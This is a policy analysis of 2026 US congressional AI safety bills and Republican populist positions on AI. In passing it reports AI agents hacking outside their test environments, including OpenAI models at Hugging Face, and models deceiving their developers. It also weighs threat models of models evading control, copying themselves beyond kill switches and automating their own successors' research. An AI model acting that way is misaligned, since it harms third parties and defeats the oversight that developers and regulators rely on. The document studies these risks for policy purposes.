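The July bill also changed which events count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had pointed out that the June draft, unlike state laws, did not treat a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident. FRONTIER does, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. But unlike the June draft, FRONTIER counts a catastrophe only if the harm comes from a single incident. If a model helped a thousand criminals steal $2 million each, the $2 billion in losses would not meet the definition unless someone could show that the thefts were one incident.

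Bullock was now enthusiastic, calling FRONTIER "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought it would be difficult to pass. His quotation comes from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so it doesn't show how opinion was divided. Surprisingly, the collection includes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which had opposed the Energy Department testing program in Blackburn's bill. Hammond liked FRONTIER because it would build "audit-and-disclosure infrastructure" instead of micromanaging how companies develop models.

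### What FRONTIER would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, each of which also has the duties of the tier below:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it, and must report serious incidents to the government.
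- A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and normally report every three months on the risks of models it uses internally.
- A very large frontier developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed private verifier.

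The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. If a company promised to test for biological risks once a year, and did so, it would pass the audit, but the verifier could still object that once a year was not often enough.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

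- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) used almost the same test. The test works reasonably well for ordinary disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, or 100 expected deaths. If the model would also save 5,000 lives through better medicine, its expected benefits are larger. But a verifier who sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction would count about 8 million expected deaths, far more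 than the 5,000 lives saved. Verifiers who disagreed about extinction would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the bill doesn't help them decide who is right.

#### Two problems with the tiers

The upper tiers require a company to have both high revenue and high spending. A startup that spent $5 billion trying to build superintelligence and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier. It would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor, and it would have to publish reports on its models only when it released them. This is odd for a bill about catastrophic risk, because a company with no products has no customers who might notice a problem.

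A more basic problem with FRONTIER's compute threshold is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise it by regulation but could not lower it. The bill directs the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient training methods, but greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold. Like the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, FRONTIER's would already miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

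#### Verifiers and incident reports

A very large developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it, much as public companies choose their accountants. A verifier might therefore go easy on a client it wants to keep. The bill discourages this mainly through the verifier's license, which the Under Secretary would have to revoke if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

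Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this system, said it would create a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill weakens that accountability by making verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without immunity, insurers might refuse to cover verifiers and few would enter the business. Under the bill, a careless verifier could lose its license but would not have to pay damages for catastrophic harm.

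Verifiers would write a report at least every six months, and a developer would have 14 days to describe how it would carry out the recommendations. The bill seems to have no specific penalty for a developer that describes a fix but doesn't make it. Fines for other violations would be up to $1 million a day, the minimum fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident, including any loss of control over a model, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its own breach at Hugging Face, so this deadline might not have produced an earlier warning.

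#### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and could take effect without warning if the danger was urgent enough. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly by making new findings. Violators could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

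FRONTIER would therefore allow a pause, but only for one model at a time and only when the danger is imminent. Companies could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order.

The same section would bar every federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. That would stop a president from inventing a legal theory to punish a company he disliked, but only if he cited that risk as his reason. It would also remove tools that officials have used. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department had to rely "awkwardly" on an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities.

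Critics raised a similar worry about a bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and said it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before.

### The dispute over state laws

FRONTIER's override of state law was narrower than the June draft's, but it had no end date. On catastrophic risk, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" governing what AI developers disclose, who audits them, or which incidents they report. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and enforce general laws on matters such as privacy.

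The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Those laws already existed, so the word "new" might have led to a lawsuit, but the summary leaves little doubt that the sponsors meant to displace them.

In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the sponsors, defended "clear, uniform" standards over a patchwork of fifty states' rules. A frontier model is the same product in every state, so requiring a company to prove its safety fifty times makes little sense. But only three states had such laws, the laws were similar, and a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford three reports. The argument is stronger as a prediction that states will eventually impose incompatible requirements.

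The opposing argument is that federal law should set minimum standards rather than a cap on state rules, because states have acted while Congress has not. A state could then fix a mistake or respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress, which had passed none of the AI bills described here by December 2026.

The July override was harder to defend because it would have taken effect before the federal requirements meant to replace state laws. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supported FRONTIER but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. If the president had signed the bill on October 1, 2026, the override would have started that day, but large developers would have had until October 1, 2027, to publish their federal safety frameworks. The rules for verifiers would have been due around the end of March 2027. If the first license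 had followed immediately, very large developers would have had until about the end of March 2028 to retain a verifier. Congress could close this gap by adding one sentence to delay the override.

#### The Senate draft

On September 10, Axios reported on a bipartisan safety bill, very probably the one that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

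A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It covers dangers that no legislator thought to list. But courts usually decide what was reasonable after someone has been harmed, so the power to block models would matter more for preventing an irreversible disaster.

Two days after the Reuters report, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to Senate leaders that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories were an unusually broad group that included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In October, Hashim and Irwin wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) that the Thune–Klobuchar bill seemed far from a deal. They also reported a fear among Democrats that Republicans would push through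 a bill of their choosing after the election, before the new Congress met.

By December, all three main frontier bills had dropped the override. Hashim and colleagues called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. That was certainly true for Democrats, but it is less clear that Republicans had changed their minds, since only one Republican was sponsoring any of the bills.

### Kill switches

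Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced FRONTIER. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

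Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. But voters give up nothing by saying yes to a poll question, and they might be less united about who may use the switch, or about shutting off a service they rely on at work.

A kill switch works best for a model that runs only in its developer's data centers. If a company publishes a model's weights, it can't switch off the copies other people have downloaded. It also can't easily switch off a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

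The Kill Switch Act might also conflict with FRONTIER. If Congress passed both, a shutdown order from Homeland Security over an imminent catastrophe could be unenforceable, because FRONTIER would let only the Commerce Secretary issue such orders. FRONTIER makes an exception for laws that expressly refer to its section on emergency orders, so adding that reference to the Kill Switch Act would solve the problem.

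Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", Hashim and Irwin reported.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, whose title suggests the same fear of systems that escape their developers.

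### Trahan's revision and the MONITOR Act

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Unlike the July bill, the new version would not override stronger state laws. It also did not carry Obernolte's name, although Trahan said the two were still talking.

The two changes are probably connected. Obernolte had promised developers "clear rules of the road" in July, Ripon Advance reported, and a single national standard was much of what the bill offered Republicans. Trahan also had less reason to compromise once Democrats had won the House. But a bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a Republican cosponsor could help it more than stronger text would.

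According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill would set up an evaluation program and let the government block dangerous models, but it has no binding federal safety standards. It therefore falls short of the September letter's first demand, that the government rather than the companies set the rules.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of what a release carried by Targeted News Service called a "major AI safety package". The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would test the models.

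Schiff (2026) had already written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. He was glad that the biggest companies were asking for regulation, but thought only a law could bind all of them. He also wrote that he had been hearing about an existential threat to humankind for years, and doubted that everyone in Congress had.

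FRONTIER and MONITOR would both let the government stop a model, but they assign the burden of proof differently. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a company may release a model unless the Commerce Secretary can show that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Under MONITOR, the company must wait until the government is satisfied, so a model could be held back because nobody knows whether it is dangerous.

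Licensing has drawbacks even when every model turns out to be safe. If a company releases a model every two months and a review takes 60 days, each model reaches the public about when its successor is finished. Officials might also refuse or delay approval for political reasons. Hashim and colleagues thought that MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. Companies have one reason to prefer it to the status quo, which is that a statute can set deadlines and allow appeals.

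### The SAFE AI Act

On September 16, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan group of House members in calling for urgent AI rules, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* (2026). On November 19, the same day as Trahan's summary, he published an outline of the SAFE AI Act with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They released the discussion draft about two weeks later.

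Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three main bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, publicly or internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Government evaluators would not depend on AI companies for business, as private verifiers would, but the government would have to compete with those companies for experts. Private verifiers could pay experts more than the government could, and companies could replace incompetent verifiers.

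Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under this rule, OpenAI could not avoid paying for the damage at Hugging Face by showing that nobody intended the attack. Paul Ohm had urged senators to consider something similar in September.

Maloy's reasons for supporting the bill were fairly conservative. She said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems are widely used, and that the bill left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Preemption of state law is a defect to a Republican who cares about states' rights, so a bill without it can still win some Republican votes.

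#### How the pacing clause could stop automated research

Under the most unusual provision, CAISI could make companies set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or do the same for the resources they use to build frontier models. It could also require them to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

CAISI would have three ways to slow or stop research that AI does without people:

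- It could limit results. If a company's models were allowed to gain 10 points a year on some capability index and its automated researchers delivered 10 points by March, the company would have to hold back until the next year.
- It could limit inputs, such as the share of computing power that a company devotes to AI research. Kokotajlo's suggestion of 10% would fit here.
- It could require people to review the work. Suppose 10,000 AI agents each proposed five experiments a day, and a researcher could properly review 20. The company would need 2,500 reviewers or far fewer experiments.

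The third power comes closest to a ban, because a rule requiring meaningful human oversight at every important step would by definition outlaw fully automated research. The first two would only slow such research. Limits on inputs are probably the easiest to enforce, because inspectors can check how a company uses its computers before a new model exists.

But the clause only permits CAISI to do these things, so an administration that wanted faster progress could leave the power unused. It also has companies "specify" the bounds, and a company would naturally choose generous ones. How strict the bounds were would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject them and impose its own.

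A much milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act from California Democrat George Whitesides, would only direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. His office presented it as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by AI company employees. The bill would not slow AI development, but it would produce the measurements CAISI would need to set a sensible limit later.

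#### The 18-month delay

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues considered this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill quickly and the president signed it on July 1, 2027, most of its measures would start on January 1, 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance that companies automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%, so on his forecast there is about an even chance that the pacing rules would start too late to control that automation, which is their purpose.

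Some delay is hard to avoid because CAISI would have to hire evaluators, write standards and take public comment, and a court could strike down rushed rules. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives the Energy Department only 90 days to start testing. FRONTIER's July text allows 180 days for its main regulations, which suggests that at least some of the SAFE AI Act does not need 18 months. Reports on automated research, for instance, could begin long before CAISI was ready to limit that research.

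The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Jacobs described them as targeted authority for "a serious and immediate danger". They would help if a model was attacking hospitals, but they are less suited to the danger of recursive self-improvement, because a company whose AI is steadily taking over its research may not present an immediate danger at any one moment.

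### The main bills compared

| | FRONTIER, July version | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Who tests or checks | Auditors and licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
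| What the government can block | Development, release or internal use, if catastrophe is imminent | Dangerous models | Any release without approval | Unacceptably dangerous releases, plus emergency halts and limits on growth |
| Effect on state law | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Keeps stronger state laws | Keeps stronger state laws | Keeps stronger state laws |
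| Start date | Emergency orders at once, frameworks and audits after a year | Unclear | Unclear | Emergency halts almost at once, most measures after 18 months |
| Sponsors | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | 1 Democrat | 1 Democrat | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican |

### One model under each bill

Suppose a company in FRONTIER's top tier trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model is no better than its rivals at hacking or designing weapons, and it behaves well in tests, but it can run an AI research project from start to finish without human help. The company doesn't sell the model and uses 10,000 copies of it to develop a successor.

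The AI Kill Switch Act would probably make little difference. It would require the company to have a way to turn the model off, but Homeland Security would have no emergency to act on. Lieu's office described the bill as a response to deployed models, so it might not cover a model that never left the company. Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, CAISI might notice what was happening and could report it, but could not stop it.

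Under the July version of FRONTIER, the company would have to tell the Commerce Department about the catastrophic risks of using the model internally, and its verifier could examine the project. Both are improvements on secrecy. But automating research is not one of the three dangers in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, so the verifier would have to argue that the project could foreseeably end with a system evading control and killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. To halt the project, the Commerce Secretary would have to find that this danger was imminent. A cautious Secretary might do so, but the company would have a reasonable case at the hearing, since there had been no problem with the model's behavior.

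An order might also come too late. It would cover later models trained largely on the first model's outputs, but if the first model had only designed its successor, and the company had trained that successor on other data, the Secretary would need to name the successor as well. If the company had trained the first model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, FRONTIER would not treat it as a frontier model, and the Secretary could not halt it however capable it was. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would have stopped its training.

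Trahan's revised bill would have much the same effect, except that it would not block California or New York from passing a stricter law on automated research.

MONITOR is stricter for any model that a company wants to sell. But Hashim and colleagues describe its licensing system as requiring approval before release, and this company is not releasing anything. It could use the model for a year and apply for a license only when the successor was ready. The government would then be reviewing the second model while the company used it to build a third.

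The SAFE AI Act directly addresses companies that use a model to develop its successor. Government evaluators would test the model before the company used it internally. CAISI could then require people to review the experiments, limit the project's computing power, or cap how much more capable the successor could be. However, if the company started the project in the law's first 18 months, most of those powers would not exist yet, and the Commerce Secretary would have to show that the model was an emergency even if it had behaved well.

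## Conservative populists and the AI companies

Several Republicans have sponsored bills to test, audit or shut down AI models, although their party usually opposes new regulation of business. Some mainly worry about security. Others are populists, who think that big technology companies already have too much power over ordinary people and that AI will increase that power.

Josh Hawley is the most prominent of these populists in Congress. His bill S. 2938 would have the government study how to prevent superintelligence, but he talks much more about wages, children and "tech barons". Campaigners for a halt need Republican votes, and they might find some among members who share complaints like his. But most of these complaints lead to remedies that would leave superintelligence legal.

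### Hawley's speech on transhumanism

Hawley gave the fullest account of his views on AI on September 4, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. His main target was transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. He compared Silicon Valley's leaders to Gilgamesh, the king in a Mesopotamian epic who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He argued that the same quest explains their "religious fervor" for AGI and superintelligence.

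Hawley objected to transhumanism on both Christian and democratic grounds, saying that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." He said that human beings are creatures and not gods, and that their limits make them good. His democratic objection concerned Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who promoted transhumanism in the 1950s. Huxley had written that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley took "a few of us" to mean an elite that would rule everyone else.

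This argument comes closer than the other populist arguments to supporting a permanent ban, because it condemns the goal of surpassing humans. The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its prohibition if certain conditions were met, but meeting them would not satisfy someone who thinks the goal itself is wrong.

But Hawley aimed the argument at people who want to remake human beings. A company that wanted superintelligence only to discover drugs could say it had no such plans. Hawley didn't ask for a ban either. He compared AI to flight and nuclear power, which Americans use under rules that stop people from landing a plane on their driveway or running a reactor in their basement.

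Other speakers shared his concern. The American Conservative called transhumanism the centerpiece of many speeches at the conference, and a Christian commentator wrote in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* that speaker after speaker denounced it. Most of the speakers were activists and writers, not members of Congress.

### Jobs, children and corporate power

Hawley said self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work almost instantly, along with about twice as many people who drive for companies such as Uber. "Most jobs should be reserved for humans," he said. Under his proposal, only people could drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. Companies would also have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine.

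A company could obey all of these rules and still build superintelligence. The rules might slow investment, though, because a system that may not drive, practice medicine or sign a contract can earn much less. The forecast of "near instantly" looks too fast. In 2026, Raw Story cited an estimate of 85,000 job cuts due to AI so far that year, equal to less than 1% of the roughly 10.5 million drivers Hawley had in mind.

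Hawley kept to this theme in June 2026, when he told the Teamsters, a union that represents many truckers, that "mega corporations" had "lost their moral compass", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

Hawley has won far more support from his colleagues on harm to children. In the 2025 speech, he cited internal Meta documents that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and said ChatGPT had encouraged a teenager to commit suicide. "No amount of profit justifies destroying children's lives," he said the following March, as Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026) reported.

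His GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for companies to offer chatbots that engage in sexual conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. Within about six weeks of its announcement in October 2025, it had 11 cosponsors. They included the Republicans Katie Britt, Tom Cotton, James Lankford and Mike Lee, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). The Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026.

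S. 2938, which Hawley introduced a month before the GUARD Act, has gained two cosponsors in 14 months. The bills went to different committees, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that Republican senators are much more willing to act on chatbots that hurt children than on loss of control. A senator can support the GUARD Act after listening to bereaved parents, while supporting S. 2938 requires at least some trust in forecasts about systems that nobody has built.

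Hawley's third complaint is about power. He described the technology of the past twenty years as "a power transfer, and all of it one-way: from us to them". He also accused AI companies of the largest copyright theft in history. In July 2025, he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would bar companies from training AI on copyrighted works without permission and let people sue over misuse of their data (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*).

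That bill could slow frontier AI more than any of Hawley's others, though he didn't present it as a way to do so. Developers would have to license enormous amounts of text or do without it. Rich companies could afford the licenses more easily than small ones, so the bill might also strengthen the firms he distrusts. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on the day he introduced it, and wtfvote.us' *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* lists no later action.

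#### Why distrust can get in the way of a slowdown

At the Rogue AI hearing in September 2026, Hawley said he was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction, but he accused AI companies of wanting to write their own regulations and of lobbying for an exemption from antitrust law. "No, to them colluding any further," he said, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

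Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel, even if safety was the only motive. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for an exemption, but Hawley has good reason to suspect that they would use it for other things. His position rules out a pause that the companies arrange among themselves, but not one that the government orders.

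The 2025 speech did include one request about frontier AI, that "the government should inspect all of these frontier AI systems". The request became S. 2938 less than four weeks later. But Senator Josh Hawley's office left it out of *ICYMI* (2025), its published highlights of the speech, which quoted the passages on jobs, children and transhumanism. His office apparently thought those themes would matter more to his supporters.

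### Hawley's liability bills

Hawley usually wants people to be able to sue AI companies. On September 29, 2025, the same day as S. 2938, he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. The act would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue a developer over a defective design, a failure to warn users, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous product, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* and its one-page summary of the bill.

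Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the Act would override state law only where the two conflict, which fits Hawley's defense of the states. The harms the Act covers include emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, wording that suits claims against chatbots. *Reason* pointed out that the First Amendment protects social media platforms from some claims of this kind and that nobody yet knows how far it protects AI companies. If courts decide that a chatbot's words are protected speech, Congress can't remove that protection by statute.

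A bigger limitation for superintelligence is that product liability claims generally require an injury. The Act would give careful companies an advantage over careless ones, but it would not give anyone grounds to stop a project that had not hurt anyone.

#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley's second liability bill followed a series of break-ins by AI agents, including the one at Hugging Face. He announced plans for it the day before the Rogue AI hearing, where he summed up the principle as "If you break it, you pay for it." On October 1, 2026, the day after the hearing, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes two kinds of civil and criminal liability:

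- An operator, the person or company using an AI agent, would be liable for knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said company executives could go to prison.

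This would partly address the problem Paul Ohm described at the hearing, the need to prove that a human intended the crime. In a case like Hugging Face, a prosecutor could easily show that OpenAI knew its models might hack, because the company was testing how well they did it. The dispute would be over whether the isolated test environment was a reasonable safeguard. Under the strict liability that Ohm preferred for some harms, it wouldn't matter whether the safeguard was reasonable.

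The bill's threat of prison matters because a company with billions of dollars in revenue can treat a fine as a business cost, but its chief executive would have to serve any prison sentence personally. However, the bill covers only hacking, so a company that built superintelligence without breaking into anyone's computers would not violate it.

It is unclear whether Hawley and Murphy have formally introduced the bill. In Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the senators "announced" it. Graham (2026) described it as introduced in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. A day later, LaCasse wrote that the senators had announced plans to introduce it, which fits Hawley's wording better.

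### The vote on state AI laws

Hawley and other populists also don't want Congress to stop states from regulating AI. They won their clearest victory on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Marsha Blackburn and Maria Cantwell led the effort, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. Two months later, Hawley mocked "conservatives out to destroy the very concept of federalism that they cherish" for the sake of Big Tech.

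The senators were less united than the vote count suggests, because some who voted to remove the moratorium would have accepted a milder version. Blackburn, whose state has a large music industry, had negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and made exceptions for laws on children's safety and performers' voices and likenesses. She abandoned it after about a day. After the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

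In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had already voted for a budget bill that contained the moratorium. In June 2025 she wrote on X that she hadn't known about the provision, that it violated states' rights, and that she would have voted no if she had known. The House had passed the bill 215–214, so her opposition could have defeated it, although party leaders might have found another vote. Greene left Congress in January 2026, before the incidents that summer.

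The vote is very weak evidence of what senators think about superintelligence. A senator who thought it was science fiction could still want Tennessee to protect its singers or Missouri to protect its children. Removing the moratorium left states free to act but placed no limit on any AI company. California passed its law on frontier developers less than three months later.

States' rights are also an awkward basis for a halt. A company facing a ban in California could move its research to Texas, so a ban would have to be national. But some of the conservatives who want Washington to leave the states alone would probably dislike the new federal department in the Sanders–Casar bill. They could more easily accept a federal minimum standard that states may exceed, as Celeste Maloy did in the SAFE AI Act.

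The moratorium's supporters continued their effort in December 2025, when President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to review and potentially challenge state AI laws. Lawmakers in both parties objected, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### The Pro-Human AI Assembly

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It was the best-known display of left–right agreement. The Future of Life Institute organized the all-day event to persuade Congress to move faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). In March, the institute had published 33 principles for what it calls a pro-human movement, one of which is that humans must remain in charge of AI.

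Sanders said that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", which is close to how Sanders talks about technology billionaires. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that they disagreed about what to do next. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI completely before turning to regulation at home.

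Lori Trahan also spoke and promoted her FRONTIER Act, which would let companies keep building more capable models. She said the act should "just be the start". The speakers could appear together because the institute's principles are broad enough to fit a ban, an audit law or a chip embargo, but members of Congress eventually have to vote on a specific bill.

Bannon went further than most people on the right by signing the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. He has a large audience, but there was little sign that he had persuaded Republicans in Congress. On the day of the Assembly, Senate Republicans held their policy lunch, and several told reporters that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). When Sanders and Casar announced their ban eight days later, the Associated Press named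 no Republican supporter.

### Massie's doubts and Moran's safeguards

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, distrusts the companies so much that he doubts Congress can regulate them. Dario Amodei had written on X that the next few months would be "an intense time for AI legislation" and that he would push for strong guardrails. Massie replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund politicians through political action committees. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

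Massie's theory could explain why none of the main frontier AI bills has passed, but there are simpler explanations, such as the Senate's 60-vote hurdle and Trump's opposition. The theory doesn't fit the moratorium vote well, because large technology companies had wanted federal law to stop states from regulating AI, and Congress refused.

Massie wanted a president and cabinet secretaries who would break out of this "doom loop". In 2026 that would have meant relying on Trump, who called the danger a hoax. Sanders shares Massie's concern about the AI industry's political spending, and at the Assembly he challenged AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want strong guardrails. But he wrote a bill instead of looking to the executive branch.

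Nathaniel Moran of Texas is much more optimistic about both AI and Congress. When he and Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, he said that AI was going to keep advancing, "and it should" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). He defended the bill as stewardship, which he explained as "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build", according to another report from Lieu's office.

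Christians use "stewardship" to mean the duty to look after what God has entrusted to people. A steward may use and improve what he looks after, so Moran can welcome more powerful AI as long as people can still turn it off. Hawley's warning about playing God leads to a different conclusion. Moran's argument would support stopping superintelligence only if nobody could build it with a reliable off switch, which is what Geoffrey Hinton fears.

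Late in 2026, Moran joined the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer in launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, meant to reduce severe risks while keeping the United States competitive. Whitesides called doing nothing or banning AI "a false choice". The caucus helps campaigners who want a ban by giving Republicans a respectable place to work on loss of control, but its founders have described a ban on AI as one of the extremes to avoid.

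### Which Republicans have backed what

The bills are a better test of a left–right alliance than the speeches. By early December 2026, Republicans in Congress had backed the following measures:

| Measure | Republicans who have backed it | Through which bills |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | None known | |
| General pause on advanced AI | None known | |
| Mandatory testing or audits | Hawley, Blackburn, Obernolte and two other FRONTIER sponsors, Maloy | S. 2938, FRONTIER, SAFE AI |
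| Kill switch or shutdown orders | Moran, Kennedy, Guthrie | AI Kill Switch Act, AI Emergency Button Act |
| Liability for harm or hacking by AI | Hawley, Maloy | AI LEAD, AI Agent Accountability, SAFE AI |
| Federal security standards for AI agents | Lawler | Stop Rogue AI Act |

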